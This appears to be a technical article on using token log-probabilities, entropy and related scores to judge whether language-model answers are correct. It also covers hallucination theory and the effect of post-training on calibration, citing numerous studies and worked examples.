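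Like a classifier's outputs, these raw scores need recalibrating on graded answers before they can be read as expected quality. Vashurin and colleagues propose using a monotonic curve, because averaging quality within bins can change the order of the answers.

### The weakest token, the runner-up and entropy

The minimum works well on the bridge sentence because the fact in doubt is in a single token. But longer answers are more likely to contain a low-probability token, and that token may have nothing to do with the facts. In the reply about artificial intelligence, the least likely token is the verb "grown", so a rule that flags anything below 0.5 would send a correct sentence for checking.

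The minimum also does not show how the rest of the probability was distributed. The date had a probability of 0.20, and the other 0.80 could have been concentrated on one other token or spread across many.

| Probabilities at the date | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Tie: five years at 0.20 each | 0 | 1.61 |
| Long tail: 1932 at 0.20, eighty other years at 0.01 each | 0.19 | 4.01 |
| Unlucky draw: 1932 at 0.20, 1923 at 0.75, 1933 at 0.05 | −0.55 | 0.69 |

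The margin is the probability of the token in the text minus that of its strongest rival. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p log p

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens share it.

The tie is the most doubtful date by margin, since any of the other four years could just as easily have appeared, but the long tail is the most doubtful by entropy, since its probability is spread over so many years. I think either measure is defensible for a date, and a developer would have to test which one finds more mistakes.

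Entropy alone would miss the unlucky draw, where the model gave 1923 a high probability but the software happened to draw 1932. As *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes, entropy doesn't depend on which token the software draws, so it is low here even though the model gave 1932 a low probability. *HALT* (2026), a method for detecting false statements from logprobs, also uses the written token's rank in the list of alternatives, which would flag the unlikely date.

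The margin between the two most likely tokens is a poor sign of uncertainty when both tokens lead to the same answer. In one of OpenAI's autocomplete tests, the user typed "My least favorite TV show", and the model gave both "is" and "My" a probability of 49.25%. The margin is zero, but both tokens could produce the same sentence, because "is" continues it and "My" starts it over.

Margins and entropies also have to be combined across the sentence. The date's entropy is 1.61 with the tie and 4.01 with the long tail. If the nine safe tokens each had one rival with probability 0.02, the mean entropy of the bridge sentence would be 0.25 or 0.49, respectively. Averaging therefore dilutes the date's high entropy, just as it dilutes a low probability. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the mean with the maximum for a similar reason. In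 tests on eight question-answering benchmarks with ten models, its score beat the other methods that need only one answer and its token probabilities, and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that generate several answers.

### Lists cut off at twenty alternatives

The entropy formula sums over the whole vocabulary, but services that return logprobs often list at most 20 tokens per step. This doesn't affect the tie, where five tokens hold all the probability. For the long tail, the list contains 1932 at 0.20 and nineteen other years at 0.01 each, which add up to only 0.39. A developer can handle the missing 0.61 in several ways.

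| Calculation | Entropy of the tie | Entropy of the long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 1.61 | 4.01 |
| Listed tokens only | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Missing probability treated as one "other" token | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| Listed probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 | 1.61 | 2.13 |

Toney-Wails and Wails added an "other" token in their experiments with dice and coins, and *HALT* rescales the listed probabilities. None of these shortcuts can overestimate the entropy. Using the listed tokens alone or adding an "other" token also reverses the order here, making the long tail look less uncertain than the tie. Rescaling keeps the order but makes 1932 look like a favourite, with a probability of 0.51.

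*HALT* reports that the top 20 tokens hold between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across twelve models, so keeping only those tokens loses little at most steps. The exceptions are probably names, dates and numbers with many possible values, which are the tokens a fact-checker would care about most.

Longer lists would not fully solve the problem because, as Toney-Wails and Wails point out, a service returns probabilities only along the text the model wrote. If the tokeniser splits 1932 into "19" and "32", the lists show alternatives to "19", and then alternatives to "32" after "19". They don't show which digits would have followed "18", so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the complete years.

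### Questions with fixed options

A developer can avoid the cut-off by giving the model a few options and asking for a single letter. Suppose the letters A, B, C and D get probabilities of 0.05, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other openings, such as "The". Dividing each by their total of 0.80 gives

P(B) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

When a multiple-choice question has four lettered options, all four letters fit easily into a list of the twenty most likely tokens, so the entropy over them can be computed exactly. Differences in wording also don't affect the score, because each answer is a single letter.

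It helps to add up the probabilities of different tokens for the same option before dividing. In OpenAI's headline test, for example, the list for one headline had two entries that both print as "Technology". It also helps to keep the total from before the division. If the four letters had a combined probability of only 0.04, B could still score 0.75, although the model would almost never have answered with a letter.

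Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this format on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It was poorer when the models had to write out the whole answer instead of a letter.

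Rescaling can only divide probability among the listed options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and putting twenty solved examples in the prompt didn't help. Good calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions therefore shows that a model can compare the options, which is easier than judging each one separately.

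### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) turns an open question into one with fixed options. The model first answers the question. It then gets a second prompt containing the question, its proposed answer, and two options, (A) true and (B) false. The score is the probability of the token for "true". "Washington" and "George Washington was the first president" can both get a high P(True), whereas the probability of either text depends on its wording.

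Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and tested it on five kinds of task: trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, short Python programs and guessing the last word of a passage. They sampled the answers at temperature 1. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for mathematics and code. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it.

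Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they generated 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a missing-word task. Its Brier score on that task was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would have scored. Adding missing-word, arithmetic and code questions to the training raised the missing-word AUROC to 0.853. It also raised the AUROC on school mathematics, which was not part of the training, from 0.624 to 0.752. P(IK) requires changing the model, so a customer who receives only logprobs can't compute it.

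They also briefly tested models trained for chat. These looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this.

P(True) did much worse in the LM-Polygraph comparison, where Vashurin and colleagues found it mostly no better than random on two models of about 7 and 12 billion parameters. They suggest that the models were too small. The models in both studies are old and small by current standards, so neither study is a good guide to how well the method works on a new one. P(True) is still a token probability, so it can be high when "True" is the wrong judgment, like the 99.59% probability of "True" in OpenAI's Ada Lovelace test.

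### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

A sum or mean of token log-probabilities gives a comma the same weight as a date. TokenSAR instead reduces the weight of tokens that contribute little to the meaning. In the LM-Polygraph comparison, this made almost no difference, with results within 0.01 of perplexity's at every output length.

Claim-Conditioned Probability did better than perplexity on long outputs. It replaces individual tokens with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the claim still means the same, so uncertainty between synonyms doesn't count against the claim. For outputs of 139 to 210 characters, Vashurin and colleagues report a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.50 for this method and 0.27 for perplexity. For outputs of one or two characters, it did worse than perplexity, at 0.59 compared with 0.71.

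Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that probabilities are the wrong starting point. Suppose a model's training data contains a question three times, with three different answers, or 3,000 times, with the same three answers equally often. The model would give each answer a probability of about a third in both cases, although it has much more evidence in the second. When they asked Llama 2 to name an American president, the most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been right. A question about the future of the universe produced a high probability, which they attributed to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

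Their method, LogTokU, uses the logits from before the softmax. It treats the K largest logits z as amounts of evidence:

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ (zₖ + 1)

Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. But the formula gives the smaller pair an uncertainty of 2/40 = 0.050 and the larger pair 2/60 = 0.033. LogTokU multiplies this uncertainty by a measure of how evenly the evidence is spread, and the inverse of the product is the token's reliability. An answer's score is the average reliability of its few least reliable tokens, which is less strict than using only the least reliable one.

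I find the theory behind treating logits as evidence weak. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't change the training penalty, which depends only on them. Ma and colleagues split the penalty into parts and argue that one of them restrains the overall size of the logits, but the other parts must cancel that effect. Treating logits as evidence also gives logits of 20 and 18 nearly equal shares, 53% and 47%.

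The test results are better support. Ma and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted an answer as right if a program rated it similar enough to a reference answer. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | Probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.798 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.664 | 0.691 | 0.718 |
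| Llama 3, 3B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.612 | 0.640 | 0.697 |

LogTokU came first on all six models, but the comparison used only one dataset, which is weak evidence for a general claim. LogTokU also needs raw logits. A service that returns logprobs has already applied the softmax, which removes the overall size of the logits, and this can't be recovered from the logprobs.

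Strong evidence in this sense can come from a false sentence in the prompt. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, applied the same uncertainty formulas to three open models. They gave the models questions with no passage, a correct passage, or one that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to contain plausible errors. On questions that the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage, the false passages often led to wrong answers with low uncertainty.

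### Using the probabilities of whole answers

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, generate ten answers to each question and work with the probability of each complete answer. Their score, PRO, keeps the answers whose probability is above a threshold and computes

PRO = −log p_K − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p_K)

where the sum runs over the K answers they keep and p_K is the lowest probability among them. A higher value means more uncertainty. With K = 1, PRO is simply the sum of logprobs for the best answer with its sign reversed. They prove that PRO can't exceed the entropy over all possible answers. Unlike most methods that sample several answers, it never compares their meanings.

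One example in the PRO paper is the question of who was the sixth president of the United States. Three of the ten answers were "John Quincy Adams", which is correct, each with a probability of 0.455, and one was "John Adams", with a probability of 0.159. The most probable answer alone gives an uncertainty of 0.788, and PRO lowers it to 0.404. But the probabilities of the three copies add up to 1.365, and those of distinct answers can't add up to more than 1, so the proof doesn't cover this calculation. If the formula counted "John Quincy Adams" once, the uncertainty would be 1.36, higher than the 0.788 from the most probable answer alone. PRO therefore seems to work partly because repeated answers lower the score, and not only because of the answers' probabilities.

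Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with five open models on three sets of factual questions, after tuning the threshold on about 100 marked questions for each combination of model and question set. The method had the best AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| PRO | 0.739 |
| Sum of logprobs, best answer | 0.715 |
| Semantic density (compares meanings) | 0.709 |
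| Mean logprob, best answer | 0.646 |
| Semantic entropy (compares meanings) | 0.618 |

The advantage over the plain sum is only 0.024, and it requires ten answers instead of one. The larger gap between the sum and the mean may be partly due to how the answers were marked. A program counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, was above 0.3. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual form of ROUGE-L favours short answers, as the sum of logprobs does. If both the score and the marking favour short answers, they will agree more often than they should. In the paper's tests, a "confidence score" that was just the answer's length did fairly well under such marking, but came last when another language model did the marking. That model's marks also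 agreed better with human judgements.

The pass mark also affects whether the mean or the sum does better. For Gemma-7B on science questions, Nguyen and colleagues report that the mean scored 0.751 and the sum 0.726 when an answer needed a ROUGE-L score of 0.1 to pass. With a pass mark of 0.5, the sum was slightly ahead, at 0.823 to 0.818. PRO scored highest at every pass mark they tried, but its lead over the better of the mean and the sum was never more than 0.022.

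## Why a probable token can be false and an improbable one true

No rule for combining token probabilities can correct for what they leave out. A token's probability can differ from the chance that an answer is right for three reasons. It is the probability of one choice of wording, it depends on the text so far, and it comes from a model that learned to imitate what people write.

### Several wordings for one answer

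Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The reply starts with "Canberra" with a probability of 0.55, "The" with 0.25 and "It" with 0.15. The last two may lead to "The capital is Canberra" and "It is Canberra". If nine in ten replies with either of those openings name Canberra, the probability that the model names the right city is at least

0.55 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.91

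A developer who looks only at the token "Canberra" would see 0.55.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect after the strings, or surface forms, that can express the same answer. These strings compete because the probabilities of all strings sum to 1. One example in the paper is a multiple-choice question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but "bathtub", which is not on the list, takes much of the probability. GPT-3 also correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

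Two good answers can differ greatly in probability. For example, as a reason for a bar to close, "it was 3 AM" had a logprob of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" had one of about −20, so the first was about 55 times as probable.

Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the probability of the same answer after a generic prompt, such as the single word "because":

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)

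A rare phrase is improbable in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so its rarity cancels out. Scoring answers by this ratio gave the best or joint best accuracy on most of the 16 test sets for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. On one set of science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. But the ratio can exceed 1, so it can rank answers but doesn't give the probability that any of them is right.

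The problem shrinks when the prompt lists the options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would only reach 0.45. In general, competition between wordings can't change which option wins if

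1 − total probability of the listed options < P(best option) − P(second option)

When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions. It could still distort the confidence score, since the true figure for a bath could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. The inequality can't rule out competition in free-text answers, because they have no list of options.

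### Probabilities that depend on an earlier mistake

A model is asked who first walked on the Moon. It gives "Neil" a probability of 0.95 and "Buzz" 0.04, and the software happens to draw "Buzz". The next token, "Aldrin", then gets 0.999. The probability of the whole name is

P("Buzz Aldrin") = P("Buzz") × P("Aldrin" | "Buzz") = 0.04 × 0.999 ≈ 0.04

The 0.999 is reasonable, because a text that has reached "Buzz" in this context will almost always continue with "Aldrin". But a display that coloured each word by its probability would show the surname as nearly certain, even though the right answer is Neil Armstrong. The uncertainty is visible only at "Buzz", where the answer went wrong.

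*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on "snowballing", in which a model follows a wrong answer with increasingly elaborate false explanations. Each false explanation may be a probable continuation of the wrong answer.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) reject token-by-token generation as a statistical explanation for hallucination, since the logprob of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. The whole-name probability of 0.04 shows the doubt about Aldrin. The surname's 0.999 is conditional on the first name, so it is a mistake to read it as covering the first name too.

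The text so far also includes the user's prompt, which may be false or nonsensical. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No continuation can be true, but the softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the possible next tokens. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device language model on 110 questions that contained a false premise. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them, and it refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

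Zhou and colleagues, whose experiments with false passages appear in the previous section, also show the effect with a single sentence. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, who was president of the United States, it answered "Joe Biden", which was out of date but correct for its training text. When the prompt added that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model named Oliver Trump with higher logits than its first answer, so a check of token scores would not have caught the error.

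### Wrong answers with high probability

Some falsehoods are probable because people often write them. Suppose 1,000 training passages discuss whether humans use only a tenth of their brains, and 800 of them repeat the myth. A model that matches its training text would give the myth a probability of about 0.8, or a logprob of about −0.22, and would accurately predict what people write about brains.

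Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out", and note that later stages of training remove some common misconceptions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that methods that compare several answers from the same model can also miss consistent errors, because the answers will agree.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, measured how often a model's wrong answers get high confidence scores. They took the average confidence of the model's right answers as a threshold and counted the wrong answers above it. When they used token probabilities to measure confidence, 21% to 32% of errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were above the threshold. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, 24% to 38% were.

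These shares are high, but the scores may still have been useful. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, wrong answers would be above the threshold as often as right ones, which is probably at least half the time.

On TriviaQA, Llama 3.3 70B made fewer errors than Llama 3.1 8B (17.4% compared with 28.8%), but a larger share of its errors was above the threshold (32.2% compared with 25.5%). In separate experiments with synthetic training data, Xu and colleagues found that such errors became more common when more of the data was false and when the false statements agreed with each other. This supports the idea that repetition makes falsehoods probable.

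In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Depending on the model, 2.5% to 9.3% of all questions received a wrong answer that scored at least 0.95. Such errors were far rarer before the models' chat training. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced such an error, 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same false name, so most were not chance results of sampling.

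Popular myths probably explain only some of these errors. Huang and colleagues found that confident mistakes were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Few people write about such subjects, so falsehoods about them have few chances to spread.

A model can also make a confident error on a question that it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked out questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put some text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the resulting wrong answers. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers scored above this threshold, both for the first token's probability and for two other measures of certainty.

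For Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 28% on TriviaQA, compared with 5% for random sets of its errors, so they were not just random slips. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi and colleagues, put the share of high-certainty errors at 9% to 43%. These results show that a high-probability error need not come from missing knowledge or from a false statement in the training text. The researchers designed the introductions to cause mistakes, so the figures don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use.

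### Improbable answers that are not wrong

If someone asks for a random day of the year, an ideal model would give each of the 366 dates a probability of 0.0027, or a logprob of −5.9. A logprob that low looks like a wild guess, but no date would be wrong. Adding the probabilities of "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" would fix the score for the bath because they are two wordings of one answer. The same fix would not work here, since 3 July and 15 June are different answers and both are acceptable.

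In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails tested this with more than the dice and coins described earlier. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as drawing a playing card or choosing a Shakespeare play. As with the dice and coins, half the runs used a plain prompt and half added words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The answers were all valid, but their probabilities varied widely. These are some of the averages for GPT-4.1:

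| Prompt | Probability if every outcome were equally likely | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Country hit by a dart | 0.004 | 0.227 | 0.19 |
| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.36 | 0.028 |

A filter that rejected scores below 0.5 would have rejected the average answer in every row but two of the plain prompts, although none of the answers was wrong. Yet all the scores are higher than a fair choice would give. GPT-4.1's lowest probability for a bingo ball was 0.04, about three times the fair value. DeepSeek-Chat was further off when asked for a uniformly random playing card. It always drew the seven of hearts, with an average probability of 0.994.

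In follow-up chats, both models could state the correct odds. Being able to state the odds of a card draw doesn't guarantee being able to draw cards at those odds, or vice versa.

Some of the DeepSeek figures are hard to interpret. The model answered "4" to all five plain requests for a die roll, although the reported average probability was only 0.3. A token with that probability would come up five times in a row about once in 400 attempts, so the returned probabilities may not describe the process that produced the answers. Each prompt was also sampled only five times, but the small sample doesn't explain the gap between the 0.994 for a supposedly random card and the 0.019 expected from a random draw.

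### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala prove that, for some kinds of fact, a model that matches the distribution of its training text must write falsehoods even if it was trained only on true statements. Myths and misleading prompts can't explain these plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations. One of their examples is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No general rule would let a model work out whether it is true.

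The proof uses an idea from Alan Turing for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If half the lunch reports in the training text appear only once, about half of future reports will describe lunches that the training text doesn't contain.

A model that matches this distribution must assign about half its probability to unseen lunches. It cannot distinguish the real ones from the merely possible ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all the unseen lunches it describes will be false.

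Kalai and Vempala's inequality holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ over possible worlds and training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The ratio of true claims to false ones is at most e⁻ˢ. The inequality relies on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false claims, and each document makes at most one claim of the relevant kind.
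- The documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- After training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, and have the same expected frequency in future text.

For example, with a million documents, M = 0.20, a million false claims for every true one, and δ = 0.01, a perfectly calibrated model has a hallucination rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.0062, or about 19%.

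The result is less exact in practice than the formula suggests. Without the assumption of equal expected frequencies, the third term grows with the size of the training set. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version of the bound becomes vacuous once there are too many documents relative to the number of unseen claims. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) considered using the inequality as an equation to predict hallucination rates. They studied only the general relationship because the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets.

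Kalai and Vempala also use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They compare how often a model writes a claim with how often the claim appears in natural text, whatever its wording, rather than comparing scores with accuracy. They call calibrated token probabilities "not particularly meaningful" for this purpose. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated on tokens but write mostly gibberish.

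The theorem therefore leaves open whether token scores can detect hallucinations, and in the simplest case it suggests that they could work well. A model that had never seen a person's birthday and spread its probability evenly would give each date about 0.0027, and that low score would be a good reason to doubt the answer. The theorem explains why a model writes many different unlikely falsehoods, but not why it repeats the same false name with a score above 0.95.

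Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training text, such as the titles of most published articles. Their result therefore does not imply that all hallucinations are unavoidable.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues extended this work in 2025 by comparing two tasks. One is to write a valid statement, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is valid. For the second task, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge. A statement passes if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

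error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

In this formula, δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and the total the training distribution gives them. As before, the training text contains only valid statements.

Suppose there are 10 true statements, all equally common, and 1,000 plausible false ones, so the threshold is 0.001. The model gives eight of the true statements 0.08 each and 100 of the false ones 0.0016 each. Everything else is below the threshold. As a judge, the model wrongly rejects 20% of the true statements and accepts 10% of the false ones, an error rate of 15%. The statements that pass have a total probability of 0.80 under both the model and the training distribution, so δ is zero. The bound is then

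2 × 0.15 − 10/1,000 − 0 = 0.29

The model must write false statements at least 29% of the time, and in this example it does so about 36% of the time.

The example also shows that a model can hallucinate often and still have useful scores. Of the statements with a probability above the threshold, 80% are true, compared with almost none of those below it. Discarding the low-scoring statements would raise the share of true ones from 64% to 80%. The remaining 20% would be false statements to which the model assigns a high probability, and these are harder to catch than the random errors in the imagined test.

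If a threshold on a model's probabilities perfectly separated valid statements from errors, the error rate in judging statements would be zero, and the inequality would no longer imply any errors in writing them. But the threshold applies to whole statements, and for arbitrary facts the proof assumes that each has one fixed wording. It gives no threshold for individual tokens in ordinary prose.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a second theorem includes the user's question and allows the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

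S − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where S is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If S is 20%, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is about 18%. The 2023 inequality would say nothing about this case at the same level of certainty. With only 364 false dates for each true one, its third term alone would be 0.82.

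Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after the first stage of training. If it weren't, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the training loss, and training tends to make such improvements. But they say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models at this stage. A system could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors but be badly calibrated in their sense.

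"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' guessing partly to the way benchmarks are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a random guess at someone's birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than abstaining. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%. Watson used a similar rule, buzzing only when its confidence was above about 50%. Under ordinary scoring, a wrong answer loses no points, so a model is not penalized for giving an answer to which it assigns a low probability.

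### How well the scores still work on short answers

Despite all these problems, logprobs usually rank right answers to short factual questions above wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues tested the mean token logprob on three open models and three sets of questions. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | TriviaQA | Mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 0.774 | 0.757 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.774 | 0.635 | 0.591 |
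| Gemma 3 12B | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.545 |

On TriviaQA, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one in 77 to 81% of random pairs. On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, the scores were only slightly better than chance, as one would expect if those misconceptions are probable text. The usefulness of logprobs therefore depends heavily on the questions. LogTokU, which uses raw logits, came first in its inventors' own comparison but beat the mean logprob in only two of these nine tests.

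The counts in Huang and colleagues' study also support using the scores, even though they wrote about confident errors. They give the following accuracy for the five chat models:

| Model | All answers | Score of at least 0.95 | Score below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 74% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 89% | 31% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 48% | 89% | 34% |
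| Qwen3-14B | 43% | 77% | 22% |

The scores have fairly good discrimination. For all five models, answers with a high score were right more than twice as often as the others. But the scores are poorly calibrated, because 0.95 did not correspond to a 95% chance of being right for any of the models.

The models in both tables are small by current standards, and the answers are short. Averages over long tasks seem to be less informative. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) recorded the logprobs of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, as it worked on scientific tasks. The mean was −0.20 on tasks with a well-defined procedure and −0.27 on harder ones that required planning or testing hypotheses, equivalent to typical token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76. This difference is small, given that the best systems completed the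 first group reliably but scored below 60% on some tasks in the second.

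## How chat and reasoning training change token probabilities

The theorems about hallucination in the previous section concern base models, which have only learned to predict text. Chatbots also go through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Post-training usually improves the answers, but it tends to make token probabilities a worse guide to whether an answer is right. Reasoning adds another problem, because the probability of the final answer then depends on pages of text that the user may never see.

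### What the training rewards

Base models learn by minimising the log loss, which is the classifiers' negative log-likelihood applied to each token of the training text. Suppose a model meets many questions of one kind and can tell only that A is the answer to 70% of them and B to the rest. If it gives A a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is exactly 0.7. A higher q reduces the loss a little when the answer is A, but increases it much more when the answer is B.

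Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes an answer, gets a reward, and becomes more likely to write answers that earned a high one. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the same questions, the average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1.

| Probability given to A | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
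|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

A model rewarded for correct answers earns the most reward by always answering A, even if A is right only 51% of the time. Its probability for A is then 1, a logprob of 0. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, rewards responses that people are likely to prefer, whether or not they are correct, but it also pushes probability towards whatever earns the reward. Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so the probabilities don't necessarily reach 1.

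Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state as a theorem that the best solution puts all the probability on one correct response, unless the training also rewards variety. This is slightly too strong, since a model that splits its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward, though the reward gives it no reason to keep the split. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with rewards for correct mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a hard school competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, was already high at 0.312 and rose to 0.362.

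They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but their figures probably come from an average or from a short part of the output. With a product, a 500-token solution could reach 0.88 only if its typical token had a probability of 0.9997.

The log loss can also calibrate whole answers, even though it works token by token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that gives 70% to its favourite answer, counting every wording of it, but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making all those wordings less likely. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. The assumption is plausible for "What is the capital of France?", where the model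 can predict its own answer before it starts writing, but less so for a long calculation.

### Measurements before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and used the logprobs of the letters A to D as confidence scores. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 in the post-trained model. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, so the extra confidence didn't reflect better answers.

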